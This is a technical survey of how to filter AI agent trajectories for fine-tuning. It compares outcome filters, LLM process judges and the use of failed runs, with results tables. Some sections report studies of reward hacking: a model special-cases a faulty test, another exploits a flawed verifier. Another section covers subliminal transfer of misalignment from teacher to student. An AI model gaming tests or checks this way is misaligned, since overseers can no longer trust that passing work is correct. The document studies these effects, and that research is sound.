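Here $s_{\text{comp}}$ measures how much of the task the agent completed and $s_{\text{rob}}$ how well it recovered from tool errors. The safety score $s_{\text{safe}}$ is 0 if the agent took an unsafe action, such as deleting data without permission or leaking private information, and 1 otherwise. The grader looks for such actions in the logs of each service and in a snapshot of the final state, because the answer alone would not show them.

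### Filters that check the process

The *WebWatcher* filter reviews each step because a run can reach the right answer by a lucky guess. After the answer check, GPT-4o examines every tool call and its result in context, and Geng and colleagues discard runs with invented content, contradictions or unjustified calls. They also require at least three tool calls to exclude one-step shortcuts, but this test is crude, since a run that guesses after three pointless searches also passes.

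*ClawTrack* replaces the yes-or-no check with a score. Claude Opus 4.8 rates each turn from 0 to 1 on whether it serves the goal ($g$), how efficient it is ($e$), how well it uses the available information ($i$) and whether the agent verifies its results ($v$). The score for turn $t$ is

$$s^{(t)} = g_t\,(0.4\,e_t + 0.4\,i_t + 0.2\,v_t)$$

and the run's process score is the average over all turns. One run completed its task perfectly but had a process score of only 0.38, because the agent spent turns 5 to 12 on irrelevant searches before it stumbled on the answer.

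To test the process score as a filter, Wu and colleagues collected about 20,000 runs by strong models. They kept runs with a correct outcome and a process score of at least 0.65, and fine-tuned three Qwen3 models on the 5,000 with the highest process scores. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on 5,000 correct runs chosen at random. The table shows the average task score on a scale from 0 to 1.

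| Student | Before training | Random correct runs | Correct runs with the highest process scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 0.285 | 0.326 | 0.410 |
| 30B | 0.439 | 0.479 | 0.569 |
| 80B | 0.505 | 0.551 | 0.637 |

Choosing trajectories by process score roughly tripled the gain from training. The task score is the fairer measure of this improvement. The improvement is even larger when measured by the share of tasks passed, but a pass also requires a good process score from the same kind of grader. The two training sets were the same size but may have had different mixes of tasks and teachers, which could explain part of the difference.

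Wu and colleagues use a lower threshold of 0.60 when they evaluate agents, and they report that it filters out 21.2% of passes as lucky. But only two of the 20 models they tested on tasks without images had an average process score above 0.65, so a low score may just mean that the agent was slow or careless rather than lucky. Averaging also hides single bad steps. If 19 turns score 0.8 and the agent guesses in the twentieth, which scores 0, the run still averages 0.76 and passes the filter.

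In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply their judge during the run. At each step, the agent proposes several actions, and the judge picks one using four equally weighted criteria: following a prescribed workflow, gaining information, planning from what is already known, and avoiding errors. The finished run must still pass all the tests. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model on 500 runs from each method and tested it on SWE-bench Verified.

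| Training runs | Tasks solved | Runs with avoidable errors | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | – | – |
| Selected by tests only | 36.6% | 32.7% | 35.2 |
| Tests, and a judge choosing among three actions | 39.3% | 31.3% | 34.3 |
| Tests, and a judge choosing among five actions | 42.6% | 27.8% | 32.0 |

The avoidable errors include opening files that don't exist and trying to replace text that isn't there. Tests don't penalize such errors if the agent recovers. This method reduces the number of them in the trajectories, whereas masking only keeps the student from imitating them.

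A stronger starting model solved 48.0% of the tasks before this training. Training it on runs selected by the tests alone lowered its score to 46.8%, while training it on runs selected by both the tests and the judge raised it to 50.6%. The judge itself could solve only 43% of the tasks, so a judge doesn't have to be better at the task than the agent it assesses. The changes in score are small enough that chance may explain some of them.

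The judge had access to the correct fix, so it could favour an action that opened the right file even if nothing earlier in the run indicated that file. A student trained on such runs may learn to act on hunches that the judge favoured only because it had seen the fix.

Zou and colleagues separate process from outcome more completely by having a reviewer, a version of GPT-5.6, read each whole run without being told whether it passed. According to the prompt, published in October 2026, final success or failure "is not sufficient to determine training value". The reviewer decides whether the run is coherent, whether the agent acted on the terminal output, and whether the work is worth learning from. It rejects runs whose core solution depends on leaked answers, tampering with internal state or bypassing a required interface, but it can keep a failed run if the diagnosis was sound.

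This filter was lenient. Zou and colleagues collected two runs for each of 1,535 tasks and kept 2,852 of the 3,070 runs. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on them raised its Terminal-Bench 2.0 score by 14.2 points to 55.8%. The tasks were also new and unusually long, so the gain doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

### How well judges find the false step

The physics experiment suggests that withholding the outcome from the reviewer is a sensible precaution. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to find the first false step in each solution, with and without the reference answer. When they supplied the answer, they warned the models that a correct conclusion doesn't imply sound reasoning. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of flawed solutions that a model flags and the share of sound ones that it passes, so guessing scores 0.5.

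| | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.796 |
| Flawed solutions in which the judge named the exact first false step | 26% | 38% |
| Right answer but a false step: solutions flagged | 52% | 44% |

About a third of the gain in balanced accuracy came from fewer false alarms on sound solutions, and the rest from flagging more of the flawed ones. The judges caught more flaws only in solutions with wrong answers, where comparing the answer with the reference is enough to reveal an error. The reference answer didn't help on the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, and the apparent decline there could be due to chance. An outcome filter leaves only runs with accepted answers, so any flaws left for a process filter to catch are of this harder kind.

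When told the answer, the judges wrongly flagged an average of 24% of the sound solutions. Of the 154 physics solutions with right answers, a filter based on a typical judge would discard about 10 of the 24 flawed ones and 32 of the 130 sound ones. The flawed share would fall only from 16% to 12%, and most of the flaws were harmless.

A better judge changes the results considerably. When not given the answer, Fable 5 passed 96% of the sound solutions and flagged 73% of the flawed ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged 97% of the flawed ones, but only because it flagged nearly every solution.

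Judges also rely heavily on the reference answer when it is wrong. When Yeadon and colleagues told judges that wrong answers were correct, the judges flagged those solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no reference. Given a false reference, they flagged sound solutions 58 points more often, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases they blamed a correct step in the argument. If the stored answer to the orders question is wrongly "14%", such a judge will tend to approve the mistaken steps that lead to 14% and find imaginary faults in the runs that end in 12.5%. This worry is realistic because 16 of the 99 physics questions that the team examined closely had a wrong or defective reference answer.

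People also often disagree about which step is wrong. In a pilot with six annotators, pairs agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. They disagreed most often about exploration, where a model tries an idea and then drops it.

Checking every step separately is more likely to discard long runs, as is the next-step rule for corrected errors. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps and one rejection discards the run, the filter keeps only 36% of sound 50-step runs. The runs that Zou and colleagues collected average 53 turns, which is a good reason to judge each run as a whole.

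Process criteria can also penalize unusual but sound reasoning. A quarter of the score in Huang and colleagues' method depends on following their workflow, which includes running tests and a script that reproduces the bug. An agent that finds the bug by reading the code and fixes it directly scores lower for skipping steps it didn't need. *ClawTrack* partly avoids this by using different criteria for exploration and for later stages, so an agent doesn't have to verify results before it has any. But its rubrics, written mostly by a language model, still describe only the approaches their writers could foresee.

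If training repeatedly rewards the process score, the student can learn to exploit it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to name the features behind a decision. When an exact check graded the explanations, the model's score on new cases rose from 0.73 to 0.87. A flawed check tested only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. Trained with that check, the model learned to name too many features, in one case eight when three were enough.

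### Honest answers that teach cheating

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) tested whether filtering out every run that ends in a shortcut would be enough to keep a model from learning to take shortcuts. GPT-4o-mini had to write short programs, and one of the test cases shown with each problem was wrong. The model could pass that test only by writing a special case for it, which counted as a hack.

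The researchers generated solutions with a prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to use special cases. The model hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones, and checked the remaining data by hand. The manual check caught two or three hacks that the LLM judge had missed. The final training set had 146 solutions, all honest.

They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these solutions, either with the original prompt or with the encouragement removed from it. The model trained with the original prompt hacked less than before on new problems of the same kind. The model trained without the encouragement hacked significantly more, although it had trained on the same honest programs.

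The likely explanation is the reasoning that came before the programs. In half of the solutions, the reasoning mentioned the test cases. In 32% the model stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it pointed out that one was wrong. In one solution, where the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, the model noted that it could build a workaround for the faulty test but wrote the correct function anyway. Such thoughts are a response to an instruction when the encouraging prompt is present, but a student trained without it learns to have them unprompted.

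Among other models, the same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but decreased it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with. In every model, though, removing the encouragement led to more hacking than leaving it in. The researchers tested only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. They did not train on the programs without the reasoning, which would have shown more directly whether the reasoning was responsible. They also think the mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

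Agent developers risk recreating the experiment because they often give the teacher special instructions and leave them out of the training data. A developer would do this by telling the teacher to get the stored answer by any means, then deleting that instruction from the data.

### Subliminal learning

A teacher model can pass a trait to its student even when nothing in the training text relates to that trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one experiment, a misaligned teacher wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and a student trained only on the correct ones still became more misaligned. An outcome filter can't prevent this, and a process filter probably can't either, because each solution may be sound.

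*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied the simplest version. A model instructed to love an animal continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter removes everything except numbers and separators. A copy of the original model, without the instruction, then trains on 10,000 of these lists and answers questions about its favourite animal.

When the teacher favored wolves, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to up to 50.4% with Qwen2.5-7B's default system prompt. With a system prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT, the share reached 97.9%. But effects this large appeared only when training and testing used the same system prompt. When the student was trained with the default prompt and tested without a system prompt, the share was at most about 13%.

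The effect also depended on how the student was trained. LoRA leaves each weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and learns an addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how complex the addition can be, and $\alpha$ scales its size. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at medium ranks, weak at very low and very high ones, and absent when they trained all the parameters. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artifact of LoRA settings. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites a contrary result by Feng, who found the effect at every rank after tuning the learning rate and the amount of data for each. It also describes the misalignment transferred in this way as real but diffuse and modest.

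The main limit on subliminal learning is that teacher and student usually have to come from the same base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect appears most consistently in such pairs. According to the theory summarised in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), a student that starts close enough to the teacher will acquire its trait by imitating its outputs, because the changes that reproduce the outputs point in a similar direction to those that produce the trait. Subliminal learning alone would not explain why the GPT-4o-mini data in the perfect-labels experiment affected other models too, but it may explain why the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself.

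More detailed traits can also pass through. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher learned an arbitrary numerical rule from 50,000 examples and then wrote ordinary text, from which the researchers removed digits and words related to the task. The student's outputs reflected the rule with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.38, compared with 0.92 for the teacher. However, this student learned from the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens at each position. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) points out that ordinary fine-tuning reveals only the token the teacher chose, which gives the student less information.

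Using a teacher from a different model family therefore lowers this risk, but the training data also needs errors that resemble the student's own, and those come most naturally from the same model. A developer who samples runs from the student itself adds no new traits except those that the sampling prompt brings out. Keeping that prompt in the training data, or not using it to ask for anything the student shouldn't learn, is an easier precaution than switching teachers.

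## Does keeping only successful trajectories give a better model?

Whether keeping only successful runs helps depends on what the developer would otherwise do with the failed ones. When the number of runs is equal and grading is accurate, successful runs usually make better training data. But failed runs can contain many good steps, so discarding them all sometimes produces a worse model, particularly if few runs succeed or the teacher is much more capable than the student.

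### What a failed run is worth

Suppose a developer has collected $N$ runs, of which a share $p$ succeeded. As a rough model, suppose each successful run improves the student by one unit and each failed run by $v$ units. Training on all the runs then improves the student by $N[p + (1-p)v]$ units, while training on only the successful ones improves it by $Np$. The filter helps only if $v$ is negative, meaning that failed runs make the student worse.

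Many experiments instead compare training sets of the same size $n$. If a fraction $p$ of unfiltered runs succeed and a failed run is worth $v$ times as much as a successful one, an unfiltered set is worth $n[p + (1-p)v]$ successful runs, while a filtered set is worth $n$. Filtering is therefore better whenever $v$ is below 1. If $v$ is 0.3, filtering is better at equal size but worse than training on every run collected. Published experiments use both designs, so some of their conclusions only appear to conflict.

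The value of $v$ depends on which model produced the runs. In a blog post, Slinko and colleagues argue that a student learns two things from a stronger teacher: how to reason and use tools, and which actions lead to success. A failed run can still teach reasoning and tool use. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues trained a model on its own programs, without a stronger teacher, and the wrong programs added almost nothing.

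### Failed runs from a stronger teacher

Step Rejection Fine-Tuning is a method for training a model on failed runs without teaching it their mistakes. Slinko and colleagues took 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed programming runs from SWE-smith, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the teacher model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on various combinations of these runs.

Slinko and colleagues used a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, as a critic. They prompted it to imagine the shortest correct solution and then label each step of a run as "good" if that solution needs it, "harmful" if it leads away from that solution, and "unnecessary" otherwise. They did not give the critic the run's outcome. They then masked only the harmful steps in the loss. Labelling 5,000 runs cost $660.

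The table shows the results on SWE-bench Verified. Slinko and colleagues tested each student seven times, and the last column gives the share of tasks that the student solved at least once.

| Training data | Runs | Tasks solved, average | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.0% | – |
| Failed | 5,000 | 27.7% | 42.2% |
| Failed and successful | 10,000 | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| Failed and successful, both masked | 10,000 | 29.4% | 41.2% |
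| Failed, masked | 5,000 | 29.7% | 43.2% |
| Successful | 5,000 | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| Successful, plus masked failed | 10,000 | 32.2% | 45.8% |

Training the student on failed runs alone gave 87% of the improvement that training on successful runs did, but adding the failed runs to the successful ones without masking lowered the score from 30.9% to 28.5%.

The best result came from twice as many runs as the ordinary outcome filter used, so it doesn't separate the benefit of masked failures from the benefit of more data. SWE-smith contains about 9,750 successful runs, enough for a nearly equal comparison. The masked failures made the student more reliable, but the last column shows that over seven tests it solved no more tasks than the student trained on successes alone.

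The critic chose the right label for only 59% of 444 hand-labelled steps. It found 28% of the harmful steps, and 40% of the steps it labelled harmful were not. These errors may explain why masking steps in successful runs as well lowered the score to 29.4%, since successful runs have fewer harmful steps to find. Masking steps in successful runs did help in *SWE-Lego*, where Tao and colleagues looked for error messages instead of using a critic.

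Some of these differences are close in size to random variation. Two tests of the same student could differ by up to 4.8 points, and students trained with different random seeds differed by an average of 1.1 points over seven tests. Adding masked failures to successful runs gained 1.3 points (95% interval: 0.4 to 2.3). This interval seems to account for variation between tests but not between training runs, so it is probably too narrow.

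Slinko and colleagues repeated the training only for the sets of failed runs. Three student models trained without masking scored 28.8%, 27.7% and 29.1%, and two trained with masking scored 29.8% and 29.5%. Masking failed runs therefore seems to have a small but fairly well-supported benefit. The table's 27.7% is the lowest of the three unmasked results, and their average of 28.5% equals the score from training on failed and successful runs together.

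In an earlier experiment, adding failed runs to the training data helped even without masking. In *NAT*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 solve school mathematics problems with a calculator tool and trained the much weaker LLaMA-2-7B on its runs. Their method, Negative-Aware Training, ends each training task with an instruction to solve it correctly or incorrectly, depending on whether the recorded run succeeded. After training, the developer always asks for a correct solution. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

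| Training data | With 2,000 successful runs | With 5,000 successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs only | 55.9% | 64.2% |
| Plus 10,000 failures by GPT-3.5 | 64.6% | 67.4% |
| Plus 10,000 failures by a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B | 52.7% | 58.0% |

Adding 10,000 failed GPT-3.5 runs to 2,000 successful ones helped the student about as much as adding 3,000 more successful runs, so each failed run was roughly 30% as useful as a successful one. The gain from adding failed runs was 8.7 points when the student had 2,000 successful runs and 3.3 points when it had 5,000. In both cases, failed runs from a model no stronger than the student made the student worse.

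The labels accounted for only part of the gain. On GSM8K, accuracy was 35.6% with 2,000 successes alone, 44.4% with unlabelled failures added and 46.9% with labelled ones. The student also copied mistakes from the failures, and its rate of faulty tool calls rose from 3.6% to 10.5% without labels and 7.9% with them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the failures improved its reasoning and planning enough to outweigh this.

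Replacing the failures with successes would have been difficult. GPT-3.5 attempted each question three times, and the third attempt increased the number of successful runs by only 11% on GSM8K and 9% on HotpotQA. A developer in that position has to either use the failures or train on a small set of successes.

### Tasks that only appear among the failures

An outcome filter removes a task altogether if the teacher never solves it. In *Exploring Expert Failures*, Lan and colleagues report that GPT-4 solved only about 35% of the training tasks in WebShop, a simulated shop. After the usual cycle of sampling and fine-tuning with Llama-3-8B as the student, about half of the tasks that GPT-4 had failed remained unsolved.

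GPT-4's failed trajectories on these tasks often showed the skill that the student lacked. For example, when every white T-shirt on the first page of results was too expensive, the student tended to buy one anyway, while GPT-4 went to the next page and then failed for some other reason.

To find such useful steps, Lan and colleagues test them with the student:

1. Choose five evenly spaced points in the teacher's run.
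2. Restore the shop to its state at each point and let the student finish the task from there.
3. If the student succeeds from a point, treat the teacher's steps up to it as useful and join them to the student's ending.
4. If the student succeeds from one point but fails from the next, assume that the teacher made a mistake between them. If any attempt later recovers from that mistake, train on the recovery but not on the steps before it.

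For each task, the method keeps at most one solution from the start, preferably the one with the fewest teacher steps. Unlike hindsight relabelling, it leaves the original task unchanged. But it needs an environment that the developer can restore to any earlier state. For example, the developer can restore a copy of the orders table but can't undo an email that the agent has sent to a customer.

The table shows the share of new tasks each student solved. The headings show the number of teacher runs, with the number of successful runs after the slash.

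| Training data | WebShop (11,338 / 4,106) | WebShop (2,835 / 1,045) | ScienceWorld (2,120 / 1,489) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the teacher's runs | 37.2% | 39.6% | 53.0% |
| All runs, labelled as in *NAT* | 37.2% | 40.4% | 54.0% |
| Successful runs only | 46.4% | 39.6% | 61.0% |
| Successful runs, plus the student's own successes | 53.6% | 41.4% | 62.5% |
| Useful steps from failed runs as well | 58.4% | 46.8% | 68.5% |

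With the large WebShop collection, the filter raised the score by nine points even though it removed 64% of the data. GPT-4 solved 35.6% of the test tasks, and the student trained on all of its runs did about equally well. A student that copies successes and failures in the teacher's proportions should perform about as well as the teacher.

Filtering the small WebShop collection made no difference. The filter left 1,045 runs, and the loss of data apparently cancelled out the gain in quality. The labels from *NAT* hardly helped in any column, although they had worked in mathematics.

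In both of the last two rows, the student gets six attempts per task in each round, so extra sampling doesn't explain the gap of about five or six points between them. Adding failed and successful runs by the cheaper GPT-3.5, which solved only 23.2% of the test tasks, raised the WebShop scores further, to 62.0% and 50.0%, but also required more attempts. The weak teacher's mistakes did little harm here because the student's own attempts had already tested the steps. Lan and colleagues report one score per condition, so the variation between seeds is unknown.

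The strongest result against filtering comes from agents that work in a command-line terminal. In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 attempt many generated tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B on the runs and tested it on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, where it had scored 2.5% before training.

| Runs kept | Number of runs | Score |
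|---|---|---|
| All | 264,207 | 12.4% ± 2.3 |
| Those the teacher completed | 104,603 | 6.7% ± 2.2 |
| Those that passed the tests | 83,448 | 5.1% ± 2.1 |

The student trained on unfiltered trajectories solved about 11 tasks, and the one trained on strictly filtered trajectories solved four or five. Pi and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the loss of data and partly to the loss of the errors and recoveries in the failed runs. The comparison can't separate these two effects because the unfiltered set was three times as large.

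The choice of tasks may also matter. A model trained only on about 140,000 unfiltered runs on tasks built from a list of terminal skills scored 12.4%, while one trained only on 124,000 unfiltered runs on tasks adapted from existing problems scored 6.2%. If the filter removed more of the skill-based runs, that alone would have lowered the score. The filter may also have rejected some correct runs, because a language model wrote the tests and the pipeline produced no reference solutions to check them against.

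*Terminal-World* (2026) partly tests the role of data volume. Its 5,723 runs also came from DeepSeek-V3.2, and the students were Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Training on a reduced dataset lowered their scores, but removing the failed runs lowered them more. If both changes removed a similar amount of data, the failed runs contributed something beyond volume. The paper suggests that these runs covered harder tasks and contained more recoveries. Training the students to make the failed runs less likely lowered scores even further, presumably because it also penalized the good steps in those runs.

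Outcome filters also tend to favour short runs, since easy tasks need fewer steps. This may be a mistake, because Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenThoughts-Agent* that selecting runs with more turns improved their training sets. The source of the tasks had a far larger effect, changing the score on a sample of SWE-bench Verified by up to about 30 points.

### Filters that measure something other than success

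An experiment can also find no benefit from filtering because its filter tests correctness poorly. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to filter programming runs without tests, so developers can apply it to any code. The teacher model, GLM-4.5-Air, works on each task twice.

In its first run, the teacher receives a randomly chosen function and a vague request to fix one of 51 types of bug related to it. Its changes to the code form the patch $P_1$. The teacher then writes a description of the change, like one that a programmer would submit to a software project. In the second run, it sees only this description and tries to reproduce the change, which gives the patch $P_2$. The filter scores the second run by line-level recall:

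$$r = \frac{|P_2 \cap P_1|}{|P_1|}$$

If $P_1$ changes ten lines and $P_2$ contains seven of those changes, $r$ is 0.7. This is in effect string matching on code. Renaming a variable lowers $r$ even if the program behaves identically, while extra changes don't lower it, just as extra words don't make an answer fail a containment check.

Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on up to 7,400 second runs, selected with thresholds of 0 (no filter), 0.25, 0.75 and 1. The thresholds performed about equally well on SWE-bench Verified at each training set size. First runs, which have no reference patch, also gave similar results. The differences between thresholds were not significant in a Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares the rankings of several groups ($H(3) = 7.19$, $p = .066$). They conclude that the degree of verification has minimal effect at this scale.

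A $p$-value above .05 doesn't show that the thresholds perform equally well. The test used only 12 results, three seeds for each of four thresholds, so $H$ can't exceed 10.4. The reported effect size of 0.52 is large. The $p$-value also relies on an approximation that is rough for groups of three. Standard tables for groups this small put the 5% cut-off for $H$ at about 7.0, which would make the difference just significant.

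Shen and colleagues treat a difference of more than twice the usual spread between seeds as probably real. Scores differed by up to 2.9 points between filtering thresholds, and the median standard deviation across their experiments was 1.2. The experiment was too small to rule out a difference of a few points in either direction. This doesn't imply that stricter filtering was better, since they judged the unfiltered runs to be at least as good as the filtered ones.

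The reference patch is also a problem, because the teacher wrote it and nobody checked it. In a run with $r = 1$, the teacher reproduced its earlier change, including any mistakes. In a run with a low $r$, it may have made a different but valid change. The experiment therefore tests a filter for agreement with an earlier attempt. A filter that accurately tested correctness might have made more difference.

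Shen and colleagues do offer evidence that line-level recall tracks correctness. Across 1,036 evaluations on SWE-bench Verified, covering more than 500,000 task attempts, they report an "extremely high correlation" between recall and the share of tasks that passed the tests. But this correlation is between the overall results of evaluations, and better models can score higher on both measures even if recall is bad at picking out a single teacher's correct runs. In addition, programmers wrote and tested the fixes used for comparison in SWE-bench, but not the patches in *SERA*.

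The teacher's reasoning affected the student's score much more than the threshold did. When Shen and colleagues deleted the reasoning from 4,200 runs and left only the tool calls, the score fell from 41% to 23%. This fits their explanation that a student can learn useful skills, such as finding the right file, even from a run with the wrong result. They expect verification to become more important once a student has learned those skills.

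Training models to reason without tools gives similar results. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) generated 63,200 answers with DeepSeek-R1, applied a filter and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 of the answers that passed. The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science after training on mathematics answers.

| Filter | Answers used | Average score |
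|---|---|---|
| None | 63,200 | 41.9% |
| Random selection | 31,600 | 41.6% |
| Shortest answers | 31,600 | 41.1% |
| Answers that a GPT model verified | 31,600 | 40.0% |

Random selection is a useful control because it separates the effect of the filter from the effect of a smaller training set. Filtering by verification did slightly worse than random selection, and no filter for programming or science answers clearly beat training on all the data. Guha and colleagues therefore left answer filtering out of their final pipeline.

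Some of their filters were unreliable. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote the unit tests that decided which programs to keep. A student trained on 16,000 examples filtered this way scored 36.0% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 38.5% for one trained on a random sample of the same size. Faulty tests or a bias towards easy problems could explain the lower score.

Another test compared two graders for selecting mathematics training examples. An LLM judge kept 114,000 examples, and the rule-based Math-Verify kept 83,000. When Math-Verify also graded the MATH-500 test, the student trained on the judge's selection scored 89.0% and the student trained on Math-Verify's selection scored 82.2%. With a different answer checker, the scores were 84.4% and 55.0%. Changing the test grader widened the apparent gap from 7 points to 29. Under either grader, the difference in the number of training examples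 may explain part of the gap.

### When a smaller, filtered set wins

Other experiments with agents support filtering. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which trains agents to improve machine-learning programs, compared training on all runs, on runs above a standardized score threshold, and on runs that beat the original program. Keeping only runs that beat the original program worked best. The filter used measured results, so it did not depend on matching an answer or reproducing a particular patch.

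*Meta-Task* (2026) started from 5,004 terminal runs that had all passed their tests, then used an LLM judge to remove the low-quality ones, leaving 3,221. Qwen3-32B scored 3.3 points higher on average when trained on the smaller set than on the full set. This shows the value of adding a quality filter to an outcome filter, but it doesn't test the outcome filter itself, since every run in both sets had passed.

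*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) compared filtering by outcome with filtering by behaviour. Its agents fine-tune other language models, and its behaviour filter looks for bad practices such as using too little training data. An agent trained on runs selected only by outcome scored 26.1, against 30.7 for one trained on runs selected only by behaviour. The outcome filter led to improvements in eight of the 12 test settings, compared with seven for the behaviour filter, but in two settings the agent never completed a successful training run. With the behaviour filter, alone or combined with the outcome filter, the agent completed at least one successful run in every setting.

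### Reconciling the results

The performance gap between teacher and student explains much of the disagreement. On WebShop, the student trained on all trajectories had already caught up with its teacher, GPT-4, so it could improve only by imitating GPT-4 selectively. On Terminal-Bench, the student trained on unfiltered data scored 12.4% and its teacher 38.2%, so the student could still learn a lot from the teacher's ordinary steps, even in failed runs.

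Guha and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They trained students of two sizes on verified and unverified versions of an earlier dataset. Verification lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's average score from 45.0% to 41.9%, but raised the 32-billion-parameter student's from 62.1% to 64.5%. Both students used the same two datasets, so a difference in the amount of data can't by itself explain why the effect changed direction. *SERA* fits the pattern less well, because its student came within about seven points of its teacher without any benefit from filtering. However, its filter didn't measure correctness.

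The number of successful runs matters too. In *NAT*, training on failures as well helped most when there were only 2,000 successes. In WebShop, adding failures did no harm with 1,045 successes but considerable harm with 4,106. The number of successes above which failures become harmful probably varies by kind of task. For example, Slinko and colleagues found that unmasked failures did harm with 5,000 successes, while Pi and colleagues found an apparent benefit with more than 80,000.

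Task difficulty is harder to isolate, because a filter that removes failures also removes hard tasks. None of the comparisons on WebShop or Terminal-Bench kept the mix of tasks fixed. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues kept it fixed in their programming experiment and found that the share of correct solutions had a clear effect. But they used the model's own solutions, so their result is weak evidence about failures by a stronger teacher.

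The smaller differences may be noise. Shen and colleagues examined 78 experimental conditions with three seeds each and found standard deviations of 0.5 to 3.0 points. They estimate that reliably detecting a one-point difference takes about 15 seeds per condition, and a two-point difference about four. By that standard, the 1.3-point gain from adding masked failures to successful trajectories needs more training runs to confirm, but the nine-point gain from filtering on WebShop is unlikely to be chance.

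A developer can separate the effect of data quality from that of data volume by training one more student on a random sample of the unfiltered runs. The sample should be as large as the filtered set and, ideally, have the same mix of tasks. If this student does as badly as the one trained on the filtered set, the filter's main fault is that it leaves too little data. If this student does better, the filter is removing runs that a student needs.
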